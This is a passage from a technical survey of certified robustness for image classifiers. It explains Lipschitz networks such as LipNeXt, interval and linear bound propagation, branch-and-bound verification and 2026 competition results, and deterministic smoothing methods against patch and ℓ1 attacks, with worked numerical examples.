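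The network's Lipschitz constant is at most L, the product of the layers' constants. If one layer stretches distances by at most 3 and the next by at most 2, together they stretch them by at most 6. The last step is to run the network on the input and divide the gap between the top two scores by √2·L.

Suppose L = 1 and the network's top two scores for an image are 2.1 and 1.5. The gap is 0.6, so the certified radius is 0.6/√2 ≈ 0.4243. Papers on Lipschitz networks usually report certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. The largest of these is about 0.4235, so this image just passes. The same evaluation of the network gives both the prediction and the certificate.

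Brau and colleagues also state the formula for other norms. The factor √2 becomes 2 for ℓ∞ and 1 for ℓ1, with L measured in the same norm. Nearly all Lipschitz networks use ℓ2. On a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ2 radius of 0.424 covers a change of just under 2/255 in every pixel value at once.

Software often estimates the largest singular value with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the radius too large. Brau and colleagues point to Gram iteration as an alternative. It approaches the true value from above, so stopping early only makes the radius smaller.

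### Why the product is too large for an ordinary network

A layer that doubles the first of two coordinates and halves the second has a Lipschitz constant of 2, and so does a layer that halves the first and doubles the second. The product rule therefore gives 4 for the two in sequence. But together they return every input unchanged, so their true constant is 1, and it remains 1 if a ReLU follows each layer. With ten such pairs in a row, the true constant is still 1, but the product is 4¹⁰, about a million. A gap of 0.6 would then certify a radius of 0.0000004 instead of the 0.424 that the true constant gives.

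The product is exact only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most. This rarely happens in trained networks, and the error compounds with depth. A factor of only 1.9 per layer gives a 110-layer network a bound of more than 10³⁰.

A better estimate of L would not be enough. In Brau and colleagues' example, a perturbation of about 0.07 eliminated the ordinary network's gap of 10.2, so the network's true L must be at least 10.2/(0.07 × √2), or about 100. No valid method could certify a radius larger than 0.07 for that image. Certifying larger radii requires a network designed to have a small L and trained to produce large gaps.

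### Layers that preserve distances

The simplest way to give a layer a Lipschitz constant of 1 is to divide its matrix by the largest singular value. This shrinks every other direction too. If a layer's singular values are 1 and 0.5 after the division, and ten such layers have their weaker directions aligned, a difference between two inputs along that direction shrinks by a factor of about a thousand. This makes it harder for the network to produce the large score gaps required for certificates.

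An orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects its input, avoids this because all its singular values are 1. It preserves every distance, as does a product of orthogonal matrices, so the product rule is exact for the linear layers. Activations can still shrink distances. ReLU maps all negative values to zero, so many Lipschitz networks instead use MinMax, which sorts pairs of values without discarding any.

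Gradient descent doesn't keep a matrix orthogonal, and Brau and colleagues sort the remedies into three groups. The oldest adds a penalty to the training loss that grows as WᵀW moves away from the identity matrix. This is easy to implement, but it makes the matrices only approximately orthogonal, so the Lipschitz constant isn't guaranteed to be 1.

The largest group trains unrestricted parameters and passes them through a formula that always yields an orthogonal matrix (or at least one with Lipschitz constant 1). In two dimensions, for example, the parameter could be any angle, and the formula would produce the matrix that rotates by that angle. For large matrices, the formulas involve matrix inverses, square roots or long series, which have to be computed in every layer at every training step. After training, a user can often compute the final matrices once and store them. Some convolutional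 designs don't allow this, and others have to convert each layer's input to frequencies and back even at prediction time.

The third approach changes the optimiser so that every update keeps the matrix orthogonal. LipNeXt, a design Hu and colleagues published in January 2026, works this way.

All of these networks also need a special training loss. A network with L = 1 trained only to rank the correct class first may do so by a tiny gap, which makes its certificates valid but their radii too small to be useful. One common loss subtracts √2·L·ε from the correct class's score during training, where ε is the target radius. The correct class then ranks first only if the gap before subtraction is large enough to certify ε. For a radius of 108/255 and L = 1, the gap must be about 0.6.

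Large gaps also require a lot of training data. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 measurement in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so designers often add images from a generative model, which has raised certified accuracy by as much as 8%.

### How LipNeXt keeps its layers orthogonal

A LipNeXt weight matrix starts out orthogonal. Each training step then has three parts:

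1. Compute the ordinary gradient and remove the part that would move the matrix out of the set of orthogonal matrices.
2. Convert what remains, scaled by the learning rate, into a small matrix A whose transpose is −A.
3. Multiply the weight matrix by the matrix exponential exp(A), which is always orthogonal and amounts to a small rotation.

The matrix exponential normally takes a lot of computation. Hu and colleagues noticed that large models train with small learning rates, so A is small and a few terms of the series are enough. If the norm of A is below 0.05, they use I + A + A²/2. They add one or two more terms for larger A and compute the full exponential only if the norm reaches 1. The extra work is at most five matrix multiplications per update.

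The shortened series does not produce an exactly orthogonal matrix. With three terms, multiplying the matrix by its transpose gives I + A⁴/4 instead of I. When the norm of A is below 0.05, this stretches squared lengths by at most 1.6 parts in a million. These errors never shrink lengths, so they add up and could reach 1.6% after 10,000 updates. Hu and colleagues therefore reset each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every epoch (one pass through the training data). The reset uses a singular value decomposition, which is too slow to run after each update.

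Convolutions need separate treatment because the optimiser works only on square matrices. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution applied to one channel at a time, with the image wrapping around at its edges, preserves distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution just shifts the channel and may flip its sign, so LipNeXt uses shifts directly. Each block mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, moves a quarter of them by one pixel (a sixteenth in each of four directions), and mixes them back. Without the shifts, accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images fell from 85.0% to 62.2%, because the network could no longer combine information from neighbouring pixels.

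The activation takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, as are those of the shifts and the final pooling step, so the certificate can use L = 1 for the whole network. Brau and colleagues caution that LipNeXt trains in low-precision arithmetic, so in practice the constant also depends on rounding.

### The cost of training and running a Lipschitz network

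LipNeXt has far more parameters than earlier Lipschitz networks. Hu and colleagues timed ImageNet training against two of them, LiResNet and BRONet, and scaled the times to one machine with eight H100 GPUs:

| Model | Parameters | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 5.3 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 10.5 |
| LipNeXt, 4,096 channels | 1 billion | 8.9 |
| LipNeXt, 5,792 channels | 2 billion | 17.8 |

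The smaller LipNeXt has about 20 times as many parameters as LiResNet but takes only 1.7 times as long per epoch. Most of LipNeXt's computation is ordinary matrix multiplication in 16-bit arithmetic, which modern GPUs do fastest. LiResNet runs the power method during training and sometimes overflowed in 16-bit arithmetic, so Hu and colleagues trained it in 32-bit. BRONet computes its convolutions in the frequency domain, which requires complex numbers.

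The extra size raises certified accuracy moderately. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, Hu and colleagues widened a 32-layer LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels, which multiplied the parameters by about 16 and raised certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. On all 1,000 classes, the 2-billion-parameter model reached 22.4%, well below the 37% that Cohen and colleagues reported for smoothing in 2019.

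Certifying an image with the finished network takes little computing time. Each 17.8-minute training epoch covers about 1.28 million images, or roughly 7 milliseconds of GPU time per image. Certification should take less, because it doesn't require computing gradients or updating the weights. At 7 milliseconds each, certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take about six minutes on one H100. Standard smoothing would take about 71 days on an A100, at the speed given earlier for a vision transformer.

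The difference matters even more when a model makes many predictions at once. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) applies Lipschitz networks to segmentation, where the network assigns a class to every pixel. One evaluation gives every pixel its own certified radius. An attacker has one perturbation for all the pixels, and the squared radii of the pixels whose class changes can't add up to more than the squared size of that perturbation. If every pixel had a radius of 0.1, a perturbation of size 1 could change the class of at most 100 pixels.

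Massena and colleagues certified street scenes of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels in less than 0.1 seconds each, around 600 times faster than a smoothing method with comparable certificates. Another smoothing method, which draws 153,600 samples, took 1,204 seconds per image.

### Interval and linear bounds on an existing network

Unlike the methods so far, which require a network built for certification, bound propagation can start from ordinary weights. It computes, layer by layer, a range containing every value each neuron can take over the set of allowed inputs. If the top class's score stays above all the others for every allowed input, the input is robust.

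A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons shows how this works. The neurons compute

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

and the score of class A exceeds the score of class B by h₁ − ½h₂. At the input (1.2, 1.2), h₁ is 2.4 and h₂ is 0, so the gap is 2.4 and the network returns A. Suppose an attacker can change each input by up to 1, so that both lie between 0.2 and 2.2.

Interval bound propagation keeps only the lowest and highest value at each step. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.4 and 4.4, and so does h₁. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so h₂ lies between 0 and 2. The gap is therefore at least 0.4 − ½ × 2 = −0.6. Since this bound is negative, the method can't certify the input.

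The input is in fact robust, because the gap never falls below 0.4. The interval calculation combined the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ = x₂ = 0.2, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ = 2.2, and no single input produces both. Intervals don't capture the fact that the two neurons share their inputs, and in a deep network the resulting error compounds much as the product of Lipschitz constants does.

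Linear bound propagation keeps some of that information by bounding each neuron with a linear function of the inputs. Here h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂, because the sum is always positive. For h₂, the difference can have either sign, so the method encloses the bent ReLU curve between straight lines. The upper line runs from 0 at −2 to 2 at 2, which gives h₂ ≤ ½(x₁ − x₂) + 1. Substituting this into the gap gives

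gap ≥ 0.75x₁ + 1.25x₂ − 0.5,

which is at least −0.1 when both inputs are at least 0.2. This is much closer to the truth but still not enough to certify. In terms of the largest change to each input, interval bounds certify this point up to 0.80 and linear bounds up to 0.96, while the true limit is 1.2.

Interval bounds take roughly as much computation as two ordinary evaluations of the network. Linear bounds take more, because the method traces each neuron's bounds back towards the input. Both give poor results on networks trained in the ordinary way, so designers often train a network to keep its bounds tight, which again moves some of the computation into training.

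### Splitting the problem to get a complete answer

Branch and bound removes the remaining error by considering each case separately. In the example, the only uncertainty is whether x₁ − x₂ is positive. If it is negative or zero, h₂ is 0 and the gap is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.4. If it is positive, h₂ is x₁ − x₂ and the gap is 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂, which is also at least 0.4. The gap is positive in both cases, so the input is certified.

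A verifier does this for larger networks by picking one uncertain neuron, splitting the problem in two, and computing new bounds for each half. If the bounds prove a half safe, the verifier is done with it. Otherwise, it splits that half again. If it finds an actual adversarial example, the input is not robust and the search ends. Given unlimited time, this search is complete for ReLU networks.

Complete verification is difficult because a network with 300 ReLU neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations of active and inactive neurons. In most problems the bounds determine the state of nearly all the neurons without splitting, but no known method is fast on every network. Brau and colleagues cite a 2017 proof that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a method that was always fast could also be used to solve a huge class of other hard problems quickly.

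The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a GPU. When a neuron is uncertain, several lines are valid lower bounds, and the program adjusts their slopes to make the final bound as tight as possible. It also uses the result of each split in the bounds for other neurons. For small networks, it can pass the problem to a general optimisation solver.

### Runtimes in the 2026 verification competition

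The 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe gives a recent picture of how long this takes. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. The problems cover many kinds of network, and each has its own time limit:

| Network | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
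| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 100% |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 61.5% |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 80.0% |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 88.5% |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 100% |

α,β-CROWN often took about 2 seconds on the collision-avoidance networks. When researchers first verified these networks, runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

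Difficulty depends on more than network size. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its 18 problems let the attacker change only one pixel. The transformers are tiny by current standards, with two or three layers, yet they were the hardest for α,β-CROWN. The transformer and residual-network problems also exclude images that simple linear bounds could certify, so these percentages understate how often verification succeeds on an ordinary test set.

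ACT's result on the transformers looks doubtful. It certified all 200 problems, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN, although it finished tenth in the main track. The designers of the problem set had removed every image for which they could find an adversarial example, so a false certificate would be very hard to detect. On two other sets of problems, ACT gave ten incorrect answers.

A newer set of problems better shows how much computing time a whole test set takes. Its designer trained six convolutional networks specifically for certification, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 reached the limit without an answer. These alone used about 35 days of computing time.

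The unfinished runs also leave the accuracy figures uncertain. At an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the verifier certified 66.0% of images for one network and ran out of time on 6.6%. For a wider version, it certified 60.3% and ran out of time on 14.3%. The true figure is therefore between 66.0% and 72.6% for the first network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the second, so either could be the more robust one.

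Branching accounts for much of what verifiers can prove. The entry SuperSimple, which used linear bounds without branching, proved 544 properties in the main track, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. On a set of malware classifiers, however, it proved 120 and α,β-CROWN proved 121. A user can therefore start with linear bounds, which take little compute, and run the full search only on inputs that those bounds fail to settle.

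### Where each method's cost falls

The methods need work at different times, which often matters more than the total amount:

| Method | Before certification | For each input |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz network | Special layers, and training for large gaps | One evaluation |
| Interval or linear bounds | Usually training for tight bounds | A few evaluations or more |
| Complete verification | Nothing required, but special training helps | Seconds to many minutes, sometimes with no answer |
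| Randomized smoothing | Usually training on noisy images | Up to 100,000 evaluations |

A Lipschitz network needs nearly all of its computation only once, so it suits systems that have to certify a stream of new inputs. The other methods repeat most of their computation for each input. Smoothing with a fixed sample count takes a predictable amount of time, whereas a verifier may settle one image in two seconds and fail to settle the next after a thousand seconds.

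A verifier also checks only one radius at a time, whereas a Lipschitz network or standard smoothing returns a radius for each image. To find the largest radius the verifier can prove, a user has to run it repeatedly, halving the range of possible radii each time. Seven runs narrow the range to less than 1% of its original width, but the runs near the true limit tend to be the slowest.

### Restrictions on architecture and access

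A deterministic bound depends on what the network computes, so each type of layer needs its own proven bound. If a designer adds a new activation or type of normalisation, someone must work out how much it can increase the distance between two inputs, or find lines that bound it above and below, before a deterministic certificate is possible. The smoothing procedure stays the same when such a layer is added.

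Writing such bounds may be starting to take less work. Two researchers built the verifier Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It came second in the 2026 competition, where it took part in every set of problems and gave no incorrect answers in the main track.

Some common layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, so new mathematics alone can't provide a bound for them. Attention, the central operation of transformers, compares each part of the input, called a token, with every other part by multiplying them together, so a token's influence depends on how large the others are. For example, if the three tokens are the single numbers 0, a and −a, and all of the layer's weights equal 1, a small change in the first token changes that token's output by (2a² + 1)/3 times as much. This factor is 1 when a is 1, 67 when a is 10, and 6,667 when a is 100, and it has no upper limit.

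Researchers have changed attention to give it a finite Lipschitz constant, for example by comparing tokens by distance instead of dot product. The bound for the distance version gets worse as the number of tokens grows. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Hu and colleagues left attention out of LipNeXt for this reason.

Bound propagation can still handle attention because it only needs bounds over a small region around one input. Verifiers used it to certify some of the transformers in the competition, but the designers had to shrink the networks and replace the usual layer normalisation, which can amplify differences without limit when the values it rescales are nearly equal.

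Most users don't train their own networks, so the larger restriction for them is that a Lipschitz network can't start from a standard pretrained model. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives up the usual guarantee to try to avoid this restriction. The system leaves the classifier unchanged and rejects inputs with a small gap between the top scores, since these could be adversarial. It uses an estimate of how fast the gap changes near each input instead of a global Lipschitz constant.

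On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the system rejected every successful adversarial example in the tests. But the local estimate can be too low, and only 62% to 82% of these rejections had a formal guarantee. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, one version also rejected 93.6% of clean images. Training the network on adversarial examples reduced this to 32.2%, but the network is then no longer a standard pretrained model. Zhang and colleagues have shown that such a detector can be fast, but rejecting a third of clean images would rule it out for most uses.

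All the deterministic methods in this section also need the network's weights. When a model is available only through an online service, a user can see its answers but not its weights, and answers alone can't bound the model. However many points the user tests, another network could give the same answers at all of them and a different one in between. Smoothing avoids this problem because it needs only the model's answers on noisy copies of each image, but standard settings require about 100,000 paid queries per image.

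## Smoothing certificates that need no sampling

Randomized smoothing needs samples because nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network under Gaussian noise. Sampling is unnecessary for a few simple models that have a formula for p_A, and for some kinds of noise with so few possible values that one can run the model on every noisy input and count the votes. In both cases the certificate has no failure probability, although it still applies only to the smoothed classifier.

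### An exact formula for linear models

A two-class linear classifier computes w·x + b and returns one class if the result is positive and the other if it is negative. Gaussian noise on x adds w·ε to the result, and w·ε is a normal variable with standard deviation σ‖w‖. A noisy copy changes class only if this pushes the result past zero, so

p_A = Φ(|w·x + b| / (σ‖w‖)).

Putting this into R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) gives R = |w·x + b|/‖w‖. The noise level cancels, and the radius is exactly the distance from x to the boundary.

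With w = (3, 4), b = 0, x = (2, 1) and σ = 0.5, w·x is 10 and ‖w‖ is 5, so the true radius is 2.0. This equals 4σ, so p_A is Φ(4) ≈ 0.99997. Of 100,000 noisy copies, about three typically fall on the wrong side of the boundary, and with α = 0.001 the Clopper–Pearson bound certifies a radius of 1.83. In about 4% of runs, no copy falls on the wrong side and the certified radius is 1.91, the maximum for this sample size and α. Certifying 1.99 would typically take around 40 million samples.

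The formula has little practical use for ordinary linear classifiers, because smoothing leaves them unchanged and the distance can be computed directly. It is more useful against poisoning, where the attacker alters the training data. Smoothing then means adding noise to the training set, so each sample requires training another model. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) cites exact methods that avoid this repeated training for linear models and for k-nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by the most similar training examples.

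### Decision stumps and trees

A decision stump compares one feature of the input with a threshold and returns one of two values. An ensemble averages many stumps and returns class 1 if the average is above one half. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller et al., 2022) showed how to compute p_A exactly for such an ensemble.

A single stump that tests whether feature x_j is above v is easy to handle, because a noisy copy of the input passes the test with probability Φ((x_j − v)/σ). Combining stumps is harder, since 500 stumps on 500 different features have 2⁵⁰⁰ possible combinations of outputs. Horváth and colleagues avoid listing these combinations by keeping only the probability of each running total of the outputs.

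Suppose three stumps test different features and return 1 with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 under noise, and 0 otherwise. After the first two, the total is 2 with probability 0.72, 1 with probability 0.26 and 0 with probability 0.02. The ensemble returns class 1 if the final total is at least 2, which has probability 0.72 + 0.26 × 0.7 = 0.902. The certified radius is therefore about 1.29σ.

This works because the noise is independent across features. Stumps that test the same feature are not independent, so the method first adds them into a single step function of that feature. It also rounds the stumps' values to a grid of about 100 levels, which limits 500 stumps to about 50,000 possible totals. The certificate is exact for the rounded ensemble.

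Horváth and colleagues compared this exact calculation with sampling on images of the handwritten digits 1 and 5. It gave an average certified radius 33.1% larger than sampling did with 100,000 samples, and it took about 0.6 milliseconds per image. The gain is much larger than the roughly 2% that an ordinary image loses to sampling error, because many of these images had a p_A so close to 1 that the sample count limited their radius.

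The exact probabilities also help with training. On a breast cancer dataset with σ = 1, Horváth and colleagues trained one ensemble on clean data, one on randomly perturbed data, and one using the exact distribution of the noise. Their accuracies under noise were 26.3%, 99.3% and 100%. But at ℓ2 radius 0.75, the second ensemble certified 8.8% of inputs and the third certified 30.7%.

Exact smoothing certified 89.6% of images of the digits 2 and 6 at ℓ2 radius 0.8, compared with 23.0% for an earlier deterministic method that bounds the worst case for an ensemble without smoothing. The classifiers and their training also differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the certificate itself.

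Data about people often mixes numbers with categories such as occupation, to which Gaussian noise can't meaningfully be added. To handle the categories, Horváth and colleagues calculate how far an attacker could move the ensemble's total by changing the most influential ones, then shift the total's distribution by that amount. On census data, their model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 with 77.5% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. Its certified accuracy was 61.7% when the attacker could change any one category and also move the numerical features by an ℓ2 distance of 0.25.

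The approach extends to a single decision tree because each leaf covers a box in the input space, and the chance that a noisy copy falls in a box is a product of one-feature probabilities. It doesn't extend to arbitrary ensembles of trees. Two trees that test some of the same features give dependent answers, so a running total no longer contains enough information, and a hundred trees with eight leaves each have up to 8¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves. Horváth and colleagues consider this limitation unimportant because earlier work found tree ensembles much easier to attack than stumps, but it excludes many of the models people use on tabular data.

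### Counting the votes a patch can change

The second way to avoid sampling does not restrict the model. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, used it against an attacker who can change every pixel inside one small square by any amount, for example by putting a sticker on a stop sign. The square can be anywhere in the image, but the certificate assumes a maximum size.

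Their "noise" hides most of the image. The version that worked best is called column smoothing:

1. Keep a vertical band s pixels wide and replace every other pixel with a special blank value.
2. Run the network on the result and record its vote.
3. Repeat for every starting column, letting the band wrap around the edge of the image.
4. Return the class with the most votes.

A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide, so this takes 32 evaluations. A patch m pixels wide overlaps m + s − 1 of the bands of width s, so a patch of width 5 overlaps 8 bands of width 4. The attacker can move at most 8 votes from the leading class to the runner-up, so the prediction cannot change if the lead is more than 16 votes. If "dog" has 22 votes, "cat" has 4 and other classes share the rest, the worst possible patch leaves "dog" ahead by 14 to 12. A lead of exactly 16 can end in a tie, and is enough only if the rule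 for ties favours the leading class.

An earlier randomized method by the same two researchers protected against changes to a limited number of pixels anywhere in the image. It kept a random selection of individual pixels instead of a band. On MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale digits, the best setting kept 45 of 784 pixels. This gives about 4 × 10⁷³ possible selections, so the method had to sample them.

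Keeping scattered pixels also works poorly against a patch. If the method keeps 25 of a CIFAR-10 image's 1,024 pixels, the chance that at least one lies in a 5-by-5 patch is about 46%. A band of width 4 keeps 128 pixels, but only 25% of the bands touch the patch. Against patches of this size, the randomized method certified at most 13.3% of CIFAR-10 images, while column smoothing certified 57.6%.

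That comparison changes both the shape of the visible region and the way of counting. To separate the two, Levine and Feizi also sampled bands at random, with 10,000 draws per image and 95% confidence. The table shows certified accuracy against 5-by-5 patches at the best band width for each method:

| Dataset | Random sample of bands | Every band, one vote each | Every band, threshold voting |
|---|---|---|---|
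| MNIST | 16.3% | 22.2% | 53.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50.4% | 57.4% | 58.1% |

Sampling error can explain only a small part of the seven-point difference on CIFAR-10. With 10,000 draws, the estimated share of votes is accurate to about one percentage point, while each band's vote counts for about three. Most of the difference probably arises because the sampling procedure assumes that all votes not cast for the top class go to the runner-up. With 8 of 32 bands exposed, it therefore needs more than 24 votes for the top class, whereas the exact count certifies the "dog" image above with 22.

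In threshold voting, the network votes for every class whose score is above a set level, so it may vote for several classes or none. This makes a large difference on MNIST because many bands of a digit image are completely black and a forced vote on them is arbitrary, whereas nearly every band of a CIFAR-10 image contains some information.

Levine and Feizi also tried square blocks instead of bands. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 block positions, so this took 0.17 seconds per image on an RTX 2080 Ti, compared with 0.006 seconds for bands. Blocks also certified slightly fewer images. On ImageNet, bands took 2.5 GPU-seconds per image. Column smoothing certified 13.9% of ImageNet images against 42-by-42-pixel patches and correctly classified 44.6% of unaltered images.

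A previous deterministic defence, which used interval bounds, certified 30.3% of CIFAR-10 images. It classified 47.8% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 83.8% for column smoothing. On MNIST, the interval method had the higher certified accuracy, at 60.4% compared with 52.4% for column smoothing.

The guarantee weakens quickly as patches grow or multiply. With bands of width 4, even a unanimous vote on CIFAR-10 can't certify a patch wider than 13 pixels. Two separate 5-by-5 patches can overlap 16 of the 32 bands, enough to turn a unanimous vote into a tie. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) makes a similar objection for medical images, where damage may be irregular or spread over several regions. Column smoothing also gives no guarantee against slight changes to every pixel, because they alter the input to all 32 evaluations.

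*Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) describes a successor, Smoothed ViT, that uses a vision transformer as the base classifier. Smoothed ViT certifies more images with less computation and loses little accuracy on unaltered ones. A transformer processes an image as a set of small squares, so it can reduce computation by skipping the blank ones.

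### Splitting noise for ℓ1 perturbations

Levine and Feizi's 2021 method applies similar counting to the ℓ1 norm, where the attacker can change every pixel but the sizes of the changes must add up to a small total. Earlier smoothing methods for this norm added independent uniform noise between −λ and λ to every pixel value and drew about 100,000 samples. With this noise, an attacker who adds δ changes any class's share of the votes by at most ‖δ‖₁/(2λ).

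The new method, Deterministic Smoothing with Splitting Noise, replaces added noise with random split points. When λ is at least one half, it works as follows for each pixel value x_i between 0 and 1:

1. Choose a split point s_i uniformly between 0 and 2λ.
2. If s_i is below 1, cut the range from 0 to 1 at s_i, and replace x_i with the midpoint of the part that contains it.
3. If s_i is 1 or more, replace x_i with 0.5, which carries no information about the pixel.

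For example, with λ = 1 and a pixel value of 0.3, a split at 0.5 gives 0.25, a split at 0.2 gives 0.6, and a split at 1.4 gives 0.5.

Two images give different results at pixel i only if the split point falls between their values there, which has probability |δ_i|/(2λ). The chance that this happens at one or more pixels is at most the sum of these probabilities, ‖δ‖₁/(2λ). Otherwise, the network receives the same input for both images and gives the same answer.

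The probabilities can be added up however the split points depend on each other, which makes an exact count possible. Added noise lacks this property, as Levine and Feizi show with a counterexample that uses two pixels and λ = 0.5. The base classifier returns class 1 if the first pixel exceeds the second by more than 0.4. If both pixels receive the same noise, their difference never changes, so the image (0.8, 0.2) always gets class 1 and (0.6, 0.4) never does. The two images are 0.4 apart in the ℓ1 norm, so under the usual guarantee the share of votes could change by at most 0.4, but here it changes by 1.

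Since the split points need not be independent, one random number can determine them all. Each pixel has a fixed offset, chosen once before training and stored with the model. The method adds the random number to every offset, wrapping around at 2λ. Stored images use only the pixel values 0, 1/255, 2/255 and so on, so split points only need to lie halfway between neighbouring values. This leaves 2λ × 255 possible values of the random number, and the method runs the network once for each.

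The offsets must differ between pixels. If they were all equal, every split point would often be above 1 at the same time, and the network would receive a uniform grey image. At the highest noise level in the experiments, this would happen in about 92% of the evaluations. The choice of offsets otherwise matters little. Across three sets, the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 varied by at most 0.65 percentage points.

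The certificate can then be computed by counting votes. Changing one pixel value by one level, or 1/255, affects at most one evaluation. If the top class leads the runner-up by V votes, the certified ℓ1 radius is V/(2 × 255). A lead of 2,000 votes gives a radius of about 3.9.

Levine and Feizi compared this with sampled uniform noise on the full CIFAR-10 test set. They trained each kind of network in two ways, on noisy images alone and with an added penalty for unstable answers, at 15 noise levels. The table gives the best result for each method at each radius:

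| ℓ1 radius | Uniform noise, 100,000 samples | Splitting noise, exact count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| 1.0 | 60.4% | 63.1% |
| 2.0 | 47.1% | 51.3% |
| 3.0 | 38.6% | 42.7% |
| 4.0 | 27.1% | 36.5% |

At the highest noise level (standard deviation 3.5), the exact count took 0.41 seconds per image and sampling took 13.44 seconds. The exact count needs about 3,090 evaluations at this level, and the two methods' times differ by nearly the same factor as their numbers of evaluations. The exact count needs fewer evaluations at lower noise levels, because the number is proportional to λ.

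Exact counting explains only part of the gain in accuracy. Levine and Feizi also tested a randomized version of their method, with independent split points and sampling. At medium noise it did about as well as uniform noise, and the deterministic version beat both, so the gain there came from exact counting. At high noise the randomized version already did much better than uniform noise. Under uniform noise, a wide range of pixel values carries no information and the network has to learn to ignore them all, whereas under splitting noise it has to ignore only the value 0.5.

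On 500 ImageNet images, the deterministic method had higher certified accuracy than uniform noise at all three noise levels tested. The gap between the deterministic and randomized versions was smaller than on CIFAR-10, especially at high noise, so most of the advantage over uniform noise there came from the form of the noise.

The guarantee covers only images whose pixel values are multiples of 1/255. This restriction is mild for stored image files, but a system that accepts arbitrary decimal values would have to round them first. The radii are also small by the standards of other norms. An ℓ1 radius of 4 covers changing four values from 0 to 255, or 1,020 values by one level each. In the common ℓ∞ test, all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image can change by 8 levels, which gives an ℓ1 norm of about 96.

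### Why Gaussian smoothing still needs samples

Splitting noise protects poorly against ℓ2 perturbations because small changes to many pixels can affect many evaluations while keeping the ℓ2 norm small. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by one level has an ℓ2 norm of only 0.22, but it can affect up to 3,072 of the roughly 3,090 evaluations at the highest noise level. An ℓ1 certificate for a CIFAR-10 image guarantees an ℓ2 radius only about 1/55 as large, so an ℓ1 radius of 4 becomes an ℓ2 radius of 0.07.

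*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional ℓp Threat Models* (Levine and Feizi, 2022) extends the method from the ℓ1 norm to measures that add up |δ_i|^p with p below 1. Small changes to many pixels count for more under these measures than in the ℓ1 norm. The method varies the spacing between split points so that the chance of separating two values rises steeply at first as the distance between them grows, then levels off, as |δ_i|^p does. In the limit p = 0, where the measure counts how many values the attacker changes, the deterministic version certifies somewhat less than the randomized one but takes much less time.

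Gaussian smoothing gives good ℓ2 radii because the noise spreads equally in every direction, so the noisy copies of an image overlap with those of its neighbours whichever way the attacker changes the image. Generating the noise in different pixels from one random number removes this overlap, as the two-pixel counterexample shows, but independent noise in each pixel has far too many possible combinations to enumerate.

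Fixing the random seed doesn't give a deterministic certificate either. Using the same 100,000 stored Gaussian noise vectors for every image would make the vote exact and repeatable, but the radius formula wouldn't apply to it. Adding those vectors to a neighbouring image gives 100,000 different inputs, and the network could answer differently on all of them.

For networks of ordinary size, p_A also has no practical closed formula. A ReLU network is linear within each region where the same neurons are active, so p_A is a sum of Gaussian probabilities over these regions. There can be far too many regions to list, and each term is a difficult integral in thousands of dimensions.

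A 2020 method produces deterministic ℓ2 certificates by approximating the classifier with polynomials, but its computing time grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. According to Levine and Feizi, it therefore applies smoothing only to the low-dimensional output of the classifier's first layers, which must have a bounded Lipschitz constant. Its inventors considered it unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

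Two methods from 2026, Laplace-bridged smoothing and RRISE, are also motivated by the lack of a formula for p_A. Both certify an image without running the network on noisy copies of it, but they approximate or predict the vote instead of computing it exactly.

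## Results where both kinds of certificate were tried on the same data

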